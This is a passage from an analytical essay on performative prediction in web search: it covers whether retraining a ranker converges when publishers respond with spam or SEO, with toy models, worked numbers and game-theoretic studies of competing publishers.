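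The problem there is the jump at ½, which no finite ε can describe. But a smooth response can also keep retraining from settling if it is too strong. In another of their examples, the outcome is always 1 + εθ, so refitting with squared error replaces θ with 1 + εθ, and ρ equals ε. With ε at 0.5, retraining from zero goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2. With ε at 2, it goes 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and keeps growing, although a stable model exists at −1.

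Retraining may never settle if the loss is not strongly convex, even when people hardly react to the model. If the loss is linear in θ, the best fit lies at one end of the allowed range, and a tiny change in the data can move it to the other end. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where retraining flips between 1 and −1 however small ε is.

### A toy model of spam

None of these examples looks much like web spam. The following toy model, the author's own illustration, is a little closer. Pages differ in quality q, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The ranker sees only a signal, which is q plus fakery, and estimates quality as w times the signal. The fakery is unrelated to quality and has mean 0 and standard deviation k·w, so publishers fake more when the ranker gives the signal more weight. The constant k is higher when faking is easier.

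The signal's variance is 1 + k²w², of which only 1 comes from quality. Ordinary least squares therefore gives the new weight

w′ = 1/(1 + k²w²)

and the average squared error of a weight w, once publishers have reacted to it, is

(1 − w)² + k²w⁴

The first term is the error from giving quality too little weight, and the second is the fakery that gets through. A ranker that ignored the signal would have an error of 1.

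If k is 1 and the weight w starts at 1, the right value for a web without fakery, publishers respond by faking, and retraining lowers w to 0.5. They then fake less, so w rises to 0.8, then falls to 0.61, and after further swings it settles at 0.682.

| k | Stable weight | Its error | Best weight | Its error | What retraining does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.848 | 0.152 | 0.771 | 0.141 | settles quickly |
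| 1 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.590 | 0.289 | settles |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.418 | 0.461 | settles, but ever more slowly |
| 3 | 0.404 | 0.596 | 0.333 | 0.556 | swings between 0.873 and 0.127 |

Above k = 2, retraining ends in a cycle. At a stable point, the weight w equals the share of the signal's variance that comes from quality. Near that point, each refit overshoots it and multiplies the remaining distance by 2(1 − w), which is below 1 only if w is above ½. The toy ranker therefore settles as long as more of the signal's variance at the stable point comes from quality than from fakery.

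When k is 3, the ranker gives the signal a high weight of 0.873 in one round, and its error is 5.24. It then cuts the weight to 0.127, and the error falls to 0.76. Publishers lose interest in faking the signal, so it looks reliable again and the ranker raises the weight. The mean error is 3.0, three times the error from ignoring the signal, even though each refit is the best possible fit to the data it uses.

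A stable weight exists at k = 3, with a respectable error of 0.596, but full retraining never reaches it. A ranker that moved only halfway towards each new fit would reach it in three rounds, with weights of 0.55, 0.409 and 0.404. Perdomo and colleagues also studied a gradual method, in which the model takes one small step at a time. Oddly, their guarantee for this method applies only when the data respond more weakly than full retraining can tolerate under their other guarantee. They left open whether the two methods really differ in this way or the gap comes only from their method of proof.

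### Stable models that serve badly

In every row of the table, the error at the stable weight is within about a tenth of the minimum. Perdomo and colleagues proved a similar general result. If the loss is strongly convex, every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of an optimal one, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that retraining can settle on the worst available model even when all three of the theorem's conditions hold. In a version of the paper's example with simple numbers, θ can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the data always equal z = 0.75θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. The conditions hold, with ρ = 0.75. Refitting sets θ equal to z, so retraining from θ = 10 gives 7.5, then 5.6, and converges to 0, the only stable model. Once the data have responded, the loss of any θ is −¼θ², which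 is 0 at the stable model and negative everywhere else, falling to −25 at either end of the range. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is 15, which is uninformative here because no point in the range is more than 10 from 0.

Retraining goes wrong here because each refit treats the data as fixed. It lowers θ slightly to fit them, the data shrink in response, and the next refit lowers θ again. This happens in Miller and colleagues' example whenever ρ is between ½ and 1. In that example a model does better by moving the data, as can happen with amplification, whereas in the toy model a ranker does worse by moving them, because of the fakery. For search, then, the risk that retraining settles on a very bad ranker seems greater with clicks than with spam, though neither example is realistic enough to establish that.

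### When the response is too strong

If ρ is above 1, a method other than retraining might still find a stable model, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding one is PPAD-hard in general. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it, and most researchers believe none exists. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player would gain by changing only their own strategy.

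Finding a stable model becomes hard almost as soon as ρ passes 1. For a model stable to within 0.001, their hardness proof applies at a ρ of about 1.07, even with squared error and data that shift linearly with the weights. They give an efficient algorithm for when ρ exceeds 1 by far less than that, roughly the fourth power of the desired precision. They also proved, without assuming that PPAD problems are hard, that some cases need exponentially many refits with any method. A search engine would have to launch a new ranking for each refit and wait for publishers to respond.

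These results describe the worst cases among models with many interacting weights. The toy model has only one weight, and its stable point is easy to find by trial and error with a calculator. Nobody has shown that a real ranker is one of the hard cases, so the results rule out a general guarantee but don't predict what happened at Google.

### Did the web respond in the same way each time?

The theorem assumes that the distribution map is fixed, but in search it has plainly changed over the years. For example, language models have made articles far cheaper to produce than they were in Demand Media's day, and in the toy model cheaper faking raises k. If k rises from 1 to 3, the old stable weight of 0.682 produces an error of 2.05, about twice the error from ignoring the signal, even though the ranker has not changed.

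Retraining can still keep the model near a stable point when the map changes, provided it changes slowly. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyzes a simpler setting where the environment drifts. As long as the model's influence stays weak enough, the starting model eventually stops mattering, but there may be no single stable model to approach. If the environment goes through a regular cycle, the model ends up cycling with it. The contraction argument also limits how far the model can lag. If the stable point moves by at most s between rounds, the model's distance from it eventually stays below s/(1 − ρ), or only slightly above. That limit equals two rounds of maximum drift when ρ is 0.5 and ten when ρ is 0.9.

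So the premise may hold well enough over a few weeks or months. But as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the theory also doesn't specify how long people take to react. It assumes that the data reach a new equilibrium and stay there until the next model arrives. Drivers may adjust to a navigation app within hours, whereas borrowers may need years to learn what a bank's model rewards. Publishers seem to fall in between, since the counterfeit sellers and pharmacy spammers took from a week to four months to recover from setbacks. Google released an update about every five weeks in 2022 and 2023, so many of its changes must have arrived while publishers were still reacting to the previous one.

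A period short enough for technology and costs to stay fixed is too short for publishers to finish reacting, and by the time they finish, the map may have changed. I know of no period in the history of web search that clearly avoids both problems.

### Was the response small?

Nobody can answer this directly, because nobody has measured ε for a search engine. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a real distribution map for any kind of model. To record one, a search company would have to launch many different rankings and collect the data after each. That would be expensive, and in some fields such experiments would be unethical. Outsiders also don't know the β and γ of Google's models.

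Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, nevertheless call the limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice", and give online search as an example. Hardt calls the influence of models in real settings a "first-order term". Both cite a browser experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, in which moving Google's first result down one place reduced its clicks by 44%.

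That is a strong response to a change of position, but ε measures the response to a change in the weights, which can still be small if few pages change places. Suppose that a small adjustment to one weight swaps the top two results in one search out of every thousand. The pages that had been first then lose 19 clicks per hundred of those searches, or about two clicks per ten thousand searches overall.

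A better argument starts from the theorem's result that there is only one stable model if ρ is below 1. In the same experiment, every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried was close to stable, so an engine that ranked by raw clicks would have several stable models. The theorem's conditions therefore cannot all hold for such an engine, whatever its β and γ. Google corrects clicks for position, which may remove the extra stable models, but only as far as the correction is accurate.

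For spam, the toy model suggests a rough test: retraining settles if more of a signal's variance would still come from quality than from fakery once the ranker had settled. In 2004, Ntoulas and colleagues judged 13.8% of English pages to be spam, which seems to meet that condition. In late 2012, nearly 60% of Google's results for certain drug searches redirected people to unlicensed pharmacies, which seems to fail it. But these figures are shares of pages and results, not of variance, and neither comes from a settled ranker. They only hint that spammers' response was weak for most searches and strong for lucrative ones, though the ranker may have to use the same weights for both.

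### Was it continuous?

Rankings can change abruptly because a tiny change in a weight can reverse the order of two pages with nearly equal scores. The page that was higher then immediately loses much of its traffic. Over billions of searches, these reversals probably average out to a smooth change. Cutoffs that affect whole sites, as in Google's helpful content system, don't average out as easily.

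Publishers could add jumps of their own. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, considered people who know a decision rule exactly and act purely in their own interest. Each either does just enough to pass the cutoff or does nothing, so the data should pile up at the cutoff and leave a gap below it. Real data rarely look like that. American credit scores from 2003 show no break at 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Yelp restaurant ratings show no significant break at the points where rounding adds half a star, even though an owner could post fake reviews to get there. Scores in New York's high school exit exams did pile up just above the cutoffs, because teachers grading them raised the scores of pupils who had narrowly missed. The pile-up disappeared after reforms in 2012 largely removed the opportunity to do this.

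Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that most people aim imprecisely, and they show that this makes the overall response smooth and brings back stable models. Publishers resemble the restaurant owners more than the teachers, because Google keeps its weights secret and a publisher who wants to stay just inside the limit has to guess where it is. Announced rules are an exception. In 2024, Google gave publishers two months' notice of its policy on site reputation abuse, so everyone affected learned the same enforcement date.

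Secrecy can't smooth the jumps caused by the engine's own cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo's *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how Wisconsin schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Actual graduation rates jump at that point, even if pupils don't know the cutoff.

Even a smooth response may be too steep for retraining to settle. In the example with the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, suppose that each publisher misjudges the engine's trust in links by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve. The share of honest links then falls gradually as θ rises. A short calculation shows that retraining settles at ½ only if the standard deviation of the misjudgements is above 0.4, on a scale where full trust is 1. If publishers guess more accurately than that, the engine still swings back and forth, but less widely. The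 evidence as a whole favours a fairly continuous response to most signals, but we can't determine from it whether the response was gentle enough.

### Was the loss convex?

Part of Google's ranking system may have roughly met the convexity condition. According to HJ Kim, Google produces most of its signals by regression. Squared error in a regression is convex, but the theorem requires the loss to curve for every page, and a page whose signal is zero adds no curvature because it fits every weight equally well. Statisticians commonly add a small penalty for large weights, which supplies the missing curvature, and Perdomo and colleagues did this in their simulations. Whether Google does so is not public.

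Neural networks such as RankBrain and BERT clearly fail the condition, because many different settings of their parameters produce the same predictions, so the loss has no single lowest point. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) measures distances between predictions instead of parameters. The usual losses are convex in a network's predictions, though not in its parameters, and the predictions are what people react to. The paper proves that retraining converges if the data depend weakly enough on the predictions. If the network can only approximate the best predictions, retraining converges to the neighbourhood of a stable model.

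Their result requires stronger assumptions about the data in return. It uses the χ² divergence instead of the earth mover's distance. The χ² divergence compares how often each kind of observation occurs under two models, and it becomes infinite if one model produces something that never occurs under the other. They also assume that, in a certain average sense, deployment can't make anything too much rarer than it was at first. In their main example, rejected loan applicants copy some features from other applicants at random, so nothing entirely new appears. Web spammers, however, have created new things, such as link farms.

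Early trained rankers don't fit this version neatly either. RankNet learned from pairs of pages, and its loss depended only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten to every score left the loss unchanged, so the loss had no curvature in that direction, although engineers could remove this flat direction by fixing the score of one page. The many changes that Google's engineers made by hand may have had no loss function. The premise is false for the neural parts of the system and plausible for the regressions, and it has no clear meaning for the rest.

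### Did the engine know what it was aiming at?

Retraining minimises a loss, and computing that loss requires the true answer for each observation. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that these answers are hard to get once people have reacted to a model. A bank can see that applicants have changed their finances, but not whether the changes made them more likely to repay. If it had a reliable automatic way to find out, it would not need the model, so it has to pay people to label the new data or wait for years.

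Search engines paid raters both to train RankNet and Panda and to check proposed changes, which gives the premise real support. But Google had far more clicks than raters' scores, and a ranker trained on clicks learns to favor what people click, which is only a proxy for what serves them.

Under the theorem, retraining can converge even with a wrong target, but to a model that is stable and bad. A known target is therefore needed less for retraining to settle than for the result to be good. A moving target does affect whether retraining settles, however, and Google's target moved. After Google introduced new spam policies in March 2024, an unchanged page that had been acceptable in February could count as a violation.

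### What a sufficient condition can claim

A defender of the theorem could fairly reply that Theorem 3.5 guarantees retraining settles if the conditions hold, but doesn't cover cases where they fail. A search engine that broke the conditions is therefore no evidence against the theorem, whether or not its retraining settled.

Retraining often settles even when the conditions aren't met. The toy model violates them for every k, because it uses squared error without a penalty, yet it settles whenever k is at most 2. Perdomo and colleagues simulated 18,357 loan applicants who adjusted three of their ten features to look more creditworthy. With the gradual method of retraining, none of their runs met the bound in their theorem, but those in which applicants responded weakly still converged. They call their conditions necessary only in the sense that, for each one, they can construct a case that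 fails without it. Mofakhami and colleagues likewise say of their simulations that the theory predicts neither convergence nor divergence outside their bound.

I find this defence convincing, but if the record of search can't be evidence against the theorem, then the theorem can't explain that record. The return of spam between updates does not show that ρ was above 1, because swings would result from either a strong response to a fixed map or a weak response to a map that kept changing.

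In the toy model with k at 3, the same weights and the same amount of fakery return every second round, indefinitely. Google's results in 2022 and 2023 did not repeat like that. Affiliate links only partly recovered from their earlier decline, and the most common newcomers were magazines, not the old spam sites. One year of data is not much to go on, but it looks more like a series of new responses than a cycle between a ranker and a fixed population of publishers.

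## Why do publishers keep changing their pages instead of settling?

Publishers respond to each other as well as to the search engine. When one site takes first place, the site it displaced has a reason to edit its page, even if the engine has changed nothing. The convergence theorem assumes that the data shift only when the ranker changes. If publishers never stop making such edits, the data keep changing under a fixed ranking rule, and the distribution map D(θ) no longer describes one set of data that a retrained model could fit.

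Game theorists would call a settled state a Nash equilibrium, a set of pages where no publisher could gain by changing only their own. Whether one exists depends partly on the ranking rule. The usual starting point is the probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977. It ranks pages from most to least likely to be relevant. For a fixed set of pages, this gives searchers the most relevant results, but *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* proves that it can be sub-optimal once publishers respond.

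### A race for first place

Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, measure how far each page is from what searchers want. Each publisher also has an original page, the one they would prefer to publish if rank did not matter, and pays for departing from it:

payoff = chance of first place − λ × distance from the original page

In the simplest example, pages lie on a line from 0 to 1. Searchers want a page at 1, and both publishers' original pages are at 0. Distances are squared, and λ is 0.8. The page nearer to 1 takes first place, and if the pages tie, the publishers split first place evenly.

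No pair of pages is then an equilibrium. If one page is ahead, its publisher can move back towards 0, save some of the cost and still win. If the pages tie anywhere short of 1, either publisher can move slightly ahead. For instance, moving from 0.50 to 0.51 costs an extra 0.008 and raises the chance of first place from 50% to 100%. If they tie at 1, each publisher gets 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and would do better to return to 0, where the payoff is 0. The same reasoning holds for any λ above ½. If λ is ½ or below, both publishers can stay at 1.

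Publishers keep changing their pages because the reward jumps at the top rank, so a tiny edit can win the whole prize. Madmon and colleagues simulated 500 games for each of a range of costs, with two publishers and random starting pages, and most games never settled. The publishers overtook each other by the smallest margin they could, and relevance climbed almost to its maximum. Then one publisher gave up and moved its page back towards the original. With no close rival left, the winner retreated too, so relevance fell sharply and the race began again.

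The principle does not cause such races by itself. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018) proved that under the same principle, step-by-step improvement always ends if authors can only choose a topic and their quality on each topic is fixed. In one example, three topics attract 50%, 30% and 20% of searches. Two authors who are equally good on the second topic first share its 30%. One of them is much better on the first topic and moves there for the 50%, which leaves the other with the whole 30%. Neither can then do better by moving. Authors in this model cannot overtake a rival by slightly editing a page. Web publishers can make such edits as well as choose topics. Demand Media chose its topics by algorithm, and anyone doing SEO on an existing page is making small edits.

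### Rules that let publishers stop

Madmon and colleagues removed the jump by giving each of n publishers a share of first places that changes gradually. Their linear rule is

share = 1/n + a × (average distance of the other pages from what searchers want − the page's own distance)

where a is at most 1/n, so that no share falls below zero. Rivals' pages now only add or subtract an amount that a publisher cannot influence, so the best page to write is the same whatever the rivals do. In the example, with a at ½, both publishers settle at 0.385.

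Publishers eventually run out of edits that gain them more than some fixed minimum. The proof adds up, over all pages, a times the page's distance from what searchers want and λ times its distance from its original version. Any edit that raises a publisher's payoff lowers this total by the same amount, and the total can't fall below zero.

The linear rule's drawback is that it sometimes shows searchers the worse page first. Suppose two pages are 0.1 and 0.5 away from what searchers want, so their relevance is 0.9 and 0.5. The probability ranking principle always puts the more relevant page first, so the top result has a relevance of 0.9. The linear rule puts that page first 70% of the time, so the top result's relevance averages 0.78. With more publishers, the rule favors better pages much less. Among ten, a perfect page competing with nine useless ones comes first only a fifth of the time.

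A second rule, softmax, makes each page's share proportional to e^(−β × distance). Raising β brings it closer to the probability ranking principle. At β = 10, the better of the two pages gets 98% of first places, and average relevance is 0.89. Madmon and colleagues found a game in which two publishers can cycle forever under softmax, with each edit benefiting the publisher who makes it. But in their two-publisher simulations, every softmax game settled. With β at 5 or 10, searchers got more relevant results in the long run than under the principle, because relevance never collapsed, but publishers moved further from their original pages.

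### Students who imitate winners

Madmon and colleagues assume that publishers know exactly how the ranker scores pages. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, studied people who had to guess. The researchers considered a real engine's logs hard to use for this, since pages appear and disappear while the engine changes its index and ranking. So they organised a competition among 52 students on an information retrieval course. The students wrote texts of up to 150 words for 31 queries such as "used car parts", nearly always five students to a query. A trained ranker with 25 features sorted the texts in each of eight rounds, and high places earned exam credit. Students never learned the features, but from the second round they saw everyone's previous texts and ranks.

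Most students held first place for at most three rounds in a row, and the most successful won 11 of a possible 24 matches. Losers gradually made their texts more like the latest winner's, for example in how many of the query's words they used, while winners tended to leave theirs alone. Raifer and colleagues compare this to spammers who stitch together text from legitimate pages. The pattern was regular enough for a program to predict which of the previous losers would win next, using only 15 measures of how the texts had changed. The program classified 87.8% of texts correctly, compared with the 75.3% it would have got right by labelling every text a loser.

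It is sensible for publishers who don't know how the ranker works to imitate the winner. Suppose they know only that the ranker's score rises to a single peak along some feature and then falls. If a text at 0.3 has lost to one at 0.6, the peak must lie above 0.3, so moving lower cannot help and the loser should move towards the winner. Raifer and colleagues proved that this rule minimises regret, the most a publisher could have gained by knowing the ranker. In their model, each round rules out some possible rankers, so publishers eventually stop editing. The students played only eight rounds, too few to show whether they would have stopped.

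The share of relevant texts fell over the competition, though the researchers were partly responsible. From the second round, they had the ranker penalise texts that resembled a relevant sample, to make students write something new. In the fifth round, they also increased the rewards for high places. Keyword stuffing, which had mostly been falling, then rose.

### Several queries at once

A web page usually competes for many searches. In *Competitive Retrieval*, Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024) model publishers who divide a page's emphasis among several queries and try to rank first for as many as possible. A page's score for a query rises with its emphasis on that query up to an ideal share p, then falls. When there are more queries (m) than publishers (n), an equilibrium exists only if p is at most 1/(2m/n − 1), where 2m/n − 1 is rounded up to a whole number. For two publishers and three queries,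 the limit is ½. When there are at least as many publishers as queries, publishers can specialise, and an equilibrium always exists.

Publishers may fail to find it, however. In the following game p is ½, so an equilibrium exists, and each publisher in turn makes the best available reply:

| | A's emphasis on the three queries | B's emphasis | Queries won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30%, 40%, 0% | 20%, 30%, 50% | A two, B one |
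| B rewrites | 30%, 40%, 0% | 40%, 50%, 10% | B all three |
| A rewrites | 50%, 30%, 20% | 40%, 50%, 10% | A two, B one |
| B rewrites | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0%, 40%, 30% | A one, B two |

The last row is the first with the publishers exchanged and the order of the queries reversed, so the same moves can continue forever.

Nachimovsky and Raiber then ran four competitions of ten rounds with 84 students, who wrote for three queries on each topic. Losers again imitated winners, but this time the winning texts also kept changing, possibly because students who had won one query still wanted to win the other two. With a ranker that combined several features, about two thirds of winning texts won all three queries, but with one based on BERT, fewer than 9% did. If BERT has had a similar effect in Google's ranking, it has given publishers another reason to keep editing.

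Winning texts became more repetitive in the competitions where students competed for one query, but more varied in those where they competed for three. The review pages that Bevendorff and colleagues tracked also became more repetitive, which fits the single-query result, although such pages probably compete for many queries.

### Rewarding pages for being different

If publishers copy whatever ranks first, an engine could favour pages that differ from the others. *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of ranking, which can reduce imitation. But *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more variety tends to mean less stability.

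One established ranking method, xQuAD, favours pages that cover aspects of the query missing from the pages above. If searchers' interests are spread symmetrically around an average, every publisher does best by aiming its page at that average, so the results settle but are all the same. If three quarters of searchers want one thing and a quarter want another, a game with three publishers may have no equilibrium. Another established method, xMMR, favours pages that differ from those above. Two publishers then settle on different pages, but with three there may again be no equilibrium.

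Reinman and colleagues also designed a ranking rule that guarantees an equilibrium exists. It fills each position with the page that would add the most value for users, given the pages already placed above. Publishers who edit in turn may still fail to reach that equilibrium, as in the case in the table above. The guarantee also assumes that publishers earn in proportion to what their pages are worth to users, which isn't true of a reviewer who earns commission on products they have never touched.

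### When language models write the pages

*CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) replaced the students with small language models, which rewrote their texts after seeing recent rankings. Each competition had 30 queries and ran for 30 rounds. The models copied winners even more than students had in an earlier seven-round competition. With Google's Gemma 2, only about half of the five texts for a query were still distinct by the end. The choice of language model mattered a lot, but the choice among three ranking functions made little difference.

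The models' edits shrank over time. The rankers always put the highest-scoring text first, as the probability ranking principle requires, yet there is no sign of the race and retreat that Madmon and colleagues found. This is likely because the models were told to stay close to their original texts but lost no points for departing from them, so they had no incentive to return to them.

Some of the sameness may come from the experiment itself, since all the players in a game used the same model and differed only in a persona such as "English teacher". Nachimovsky and Raiber found that students who used AI tools copied less from earlier texts than students without them. The simulated competitors could also have been stronger, since *RLRF* (2025) reports that language models trained on a ranker's feedback outperform models that are only prompted.

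### Publishers who game the cutoff and publishers who don't

In all these games the ranking rule stays fixed. Jagadeesan and colleagues also studied retraining when some people game a known cutoff perfectly and others never react. A cutoff is locally stable if no small adjustment would improve its performance on the data it produces. Such a cutoff exists if everyone games or if nobody does, but with any mixture of the two, retraining keeps moving the cutoff back and forth between a low value and a higher one because no stable cutoff exists.

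An example with invented numbers shows why publishers keep changing their pages. Each page has a score between 0 and 1 that equals its chance of being good, the scores are spread evenly, and gaming can add up to 0.3. A search engine designed to select pages more likely to be good than bad starts with a cutoff of 0.5. Publishers who game the ranking raise pages with true scores between 0.2 and 0.5 to exactly 0.5. Most of these pages are bad, so retraining moves the cutoff just above 0.5, and the publishers raise the pages' scores again. If every publisher does this, the cutoff stops rising at 0.65, where half the pages gathered at the cutoff are good.

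Now suppose that one publisher in ten never games. As the cutoff climbs, it excludes more of these publishers' pages with scores above 0.5, most of which are good. The gamers in that range have all moved up to the cutoff, so the engine's data show only honest pages just below it. Once the cutoff reaches 0.646, letting those pages in becomes the better choice on that data, and retraining drops the cutoff back to 0.5. Gamers with worse pages then get in too, and the cutoff starts climbing again. If nine publishers in ten never game, the drop comes at 0.572, so the swing is about half as large.

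These swings depend on gamers hitting the cutoff exactly. In the model that Jagadeesan and colleagues prefer, people aim imprecisely, and a locally stable cutoff exists again, even in a mixed population. They cite a field experiment in Kenya in which people earned a reward if an app classed them as high earners. Even those who saw the app's exact formula responded very unevenly, and those who didn't often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

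The history of search only weakly supports the prediction of swings. Google sometimes followed strict measures with looser ones. In 2016 Penguin moved from demoting sites towards ignoring bad links, and the August 2024 core update tried to show more small sites after many had lost visitors the previous September. But these changes affected different systems, the first came after years of complaints, and they don't look much like one cutoff moving up and down with each retraining.

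The noisier model describes publishers better but is harder to refute. It predicts that a stable cutoff exists, but not that retraining will find it, and the cutoff would move whenever spam became cheaper. So Google's continuing spam updates are not evidence against the model.

### New sites, dishonest edits and the number of players

These games may be unrealistic models of spam. Reinman and colleagues consider only edits that do not harm quality. The competition run by Raifer and colleagues ranked any copy of another text last and sometimes demoted keyword-stuffed texts. The games also have a small, fixed set of players. Madmon and colleagues mostly simulate two publishers, and *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) simulates five, a common number of pages for an AI system to retrieve when answering a question.

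The small number of publishers does not bias the results in one direction. Extra publishers help when they can specialise in different queries, but a third publisher can destroy the equilibrium under diversified ranking. Dishonest edits matter more, because they may change the effect of competition. Madmon and colleagues describe competition that makes pages more relevant until a publisher gives up. If publishers can instead fake whatever the ranker measures, competition may make search results worse from the start.

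New sites change this account the most. A spammer who opens one has no original page to return to, so λ is close to zero and the spammer has no reason to retreat. After a demotion, the spammer can abandon the site and start another, as sellers of counterfeit goods did within a week or two of losing a web address. The pages in the index then keep changing even if nobody edits an existing one.

But retraining can settle while individual publishers keep changing their pages, as long as the overall mix of pages, which D(θ) describes, stays about the same. When the counterfeit campaign KEY lost its places in the search results, another campaign soon filled results for some of the same searches. If arrivals and departures balanced like this everywhere, a ranker could settle. The product reviews in Google's results had not reached such a balance in 2022 and 2023, since affiliate links continued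 to increase between updates.

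## Do the weaker guarantees fit the record better?

Publishers react late, and they change their pages for many reasons besides ranking. The original convergence theorem leaves out both facts and also requires publishers to respond only weakly to the ranker. Researchers have since relaxed these conditions one or two at a time. A search engine can meet the relaxed conditions more easily, but some of the new guarantees rule out so little that almost any record would fit them.

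### Publishers who react late

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, added memory to the theory. In their model, new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model in use:

new data = Tr(old data; θ)

The rule Tr is the same in every round. In one version, a fixed share of people react to the current model in each round while the others carry on as before. In another, groups hear about new models at different speeds, so one group reacts to the latest model while another still reacts to an older one.

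Slow reactions by publishers can stabilize a ranker. In the toy model of spam, when faking is easy (k = 3) and all publishers react at once, retraining makes the weight alternate forever between 0.873 and 0.127. If a random half of publishers react between updates, the weight goes 1, 0.18, 0.29, 0.39, 0.41 and settles at 0.404. A short calculation shows that swings near 0.404 die out as long as fewer than 91% of publishers react in time, because the unchanged pages keep the engine from overcorrecting. Many of Google's updates probably arrived while publishers were still reacting to the previous one. This overlap violates the original theory's assumptions, but it may have helped stabilize the rankings.

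Memory makes retraining less stable when effects accumulate. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the outcome in each round is 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × θ, and refitting sets θ to the latest outcome. Each retraining then multiplies the gap between successive models by 2ε, so retraining fails to settle if ε is above ½. Without the memory term, it would settle for any ε below 1.

More generally, suppose a share c of the previous outcome carries over and the model adds e × θ in each round. If the engine keeps its model fixed, a unit change in θ eventually moves the data by e/(1 − c). Even a response of 0.2 per round adds up to 2 if 90% carries over, and repeated retraining then diverges. Links carry over more than edited text does, since a link that a page gained through its high rank usually stays online. An experiment that measures only immediate responses, like the browser study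 of clicks, can therefore greatly understate a ranker's long-run influence.

Brown and colleagues also considered an engine that retrains only after the data stop changing. When groups react at different speeds, this takes about as many rounds as constant retraining but far fewer refits. Penguin's long gaps between refreshes gave publishers time to react, but they also kept repaired sites demoted, a harm that the model does not include.

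The convergence proof requires the data to settle whenever the model stays the same. The simulated publishers who kept overtaking each other under a fixed ranking rule did not meet this condition, and real publishers of product reviews apparently did not either.

### Changes the ranker did not cause

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, split the data into a part that reacts to the model and a part that changes for outside reasons:

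Dₜ(θ) = (1 − a) × D(θ) + a × Pₜ

Pₜ is the outside part of the data in round t, and a is its share, which may also vary over time. Each retraining now multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − a)ρ instead of ρ. If ρ is 1.5, the original theorem gives no guarantee, but an outside share of 40% lowers the factor to 0.9.

Honest publishers who never react to the ranker can provide this outside share. In the toy model, retraining at k = 3 settles once five ninths of pages, or 56%, stay free of fakery whatever the engine does. Ntoulas and colleagues judged that 86% of English pages in 2004 were not spam. If none of those pages reacted, the toy ranker would settle for any k up to 5.4. If the outside share were only 40%, as the drug searches of late 2012 might suggest, the ranker would keep swinging at k = 3. These figures are only illustrative, because honest publishers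 also do SEO and a share of search results is not a share of the web.

The outside part can also move the stable model itself. Lee and Zrnic add up the engine's excess loss over all rounds, compared with the stable model of each round. They prove that this total is at most proportional to

(initial distance from the stable model + total distance the stable model moves) / (1 − (1 − a)ρ)

if a is the smallest outside share in any round. A large outside share therefore helps when the outside data hold still and hurts when they jump around. The two researchers simulated this with credit records for 30,000 people, some of whose features responded to the model. When they redrew the average features of the outside group at random every round, a quickly shrinking outside share gave the lowest excess loss. When they kept the group fixed, the ranking reversed and a permanent outside share of 100% did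 best.

This matches the history of search better than a theory in which only the ranker changes the web. The spread of phones, for example, belongs in Pₜ. Language models fit less well because they changed how publishers respond to a given ranker. That response is D(θ), which Lee and Zrnic's theorems assume is fixed.

The guarantee is also hard to test, because a test would require an estimate of where the stable ranker was each month.

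### Training on old data as well

An engine can also retrain on a blend of data from several earlier rounds. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach, mainly in the version of the theory that measures distances between predictions. In that version, a counterpart of ρ normally has to stay below 1, but averaging the last two rounds raises the limit to about 1.155 in some cases.

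They also proved a limit on how much old data can help in the worst case. For some problems that meet the original theorem's assumptions, no blend can multiply the distance to the stable point by less than about ρ/2 per round. If ρ is 0.9, retraining on the latest data takes up to 44 rounds to cut the distance to a hundredth, and blending could at best reduce that to about six. In their simulation of credit scoring, using data from two rounds instead of one nearly halved the change in loss that each new model caused. Longer histories brought smaller gains.

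Old data help more in the toy model, because the engine's errors alternate in direction and averaging cancels them. At k = 3, averaging two rounds replaces the endless cycle with swings that shrink. Pooling all past rounds gives weights of 1, 0.10, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.29. The weight reaches 0.399 by the twentieth round and settles at 0.404, with an error of 0.596.

Pooling helps much less with amplification, where data move in the same direction as the model. In the earlier example where the outcome is always 1 + 2θ, pooling gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, which grows more slowly than before but still without limit.

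Old data also go stale. Suppose the toy ranker has pooled 200 rounds at k = 1 when faking becomes easier and k rises to 3. Its error stays above 1 for about 30 more rounds, during which it would do better to ignore the signal. Google's Navboost table keeps 13 months of clicks, a period that would include about eleven updates at the pace of 2022 and 2023. This gives Google some of the benefit of averaging without relying on clicks from a decade ago, though the public evidence does not show why Google chose 13 months.

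### Low regret without settling

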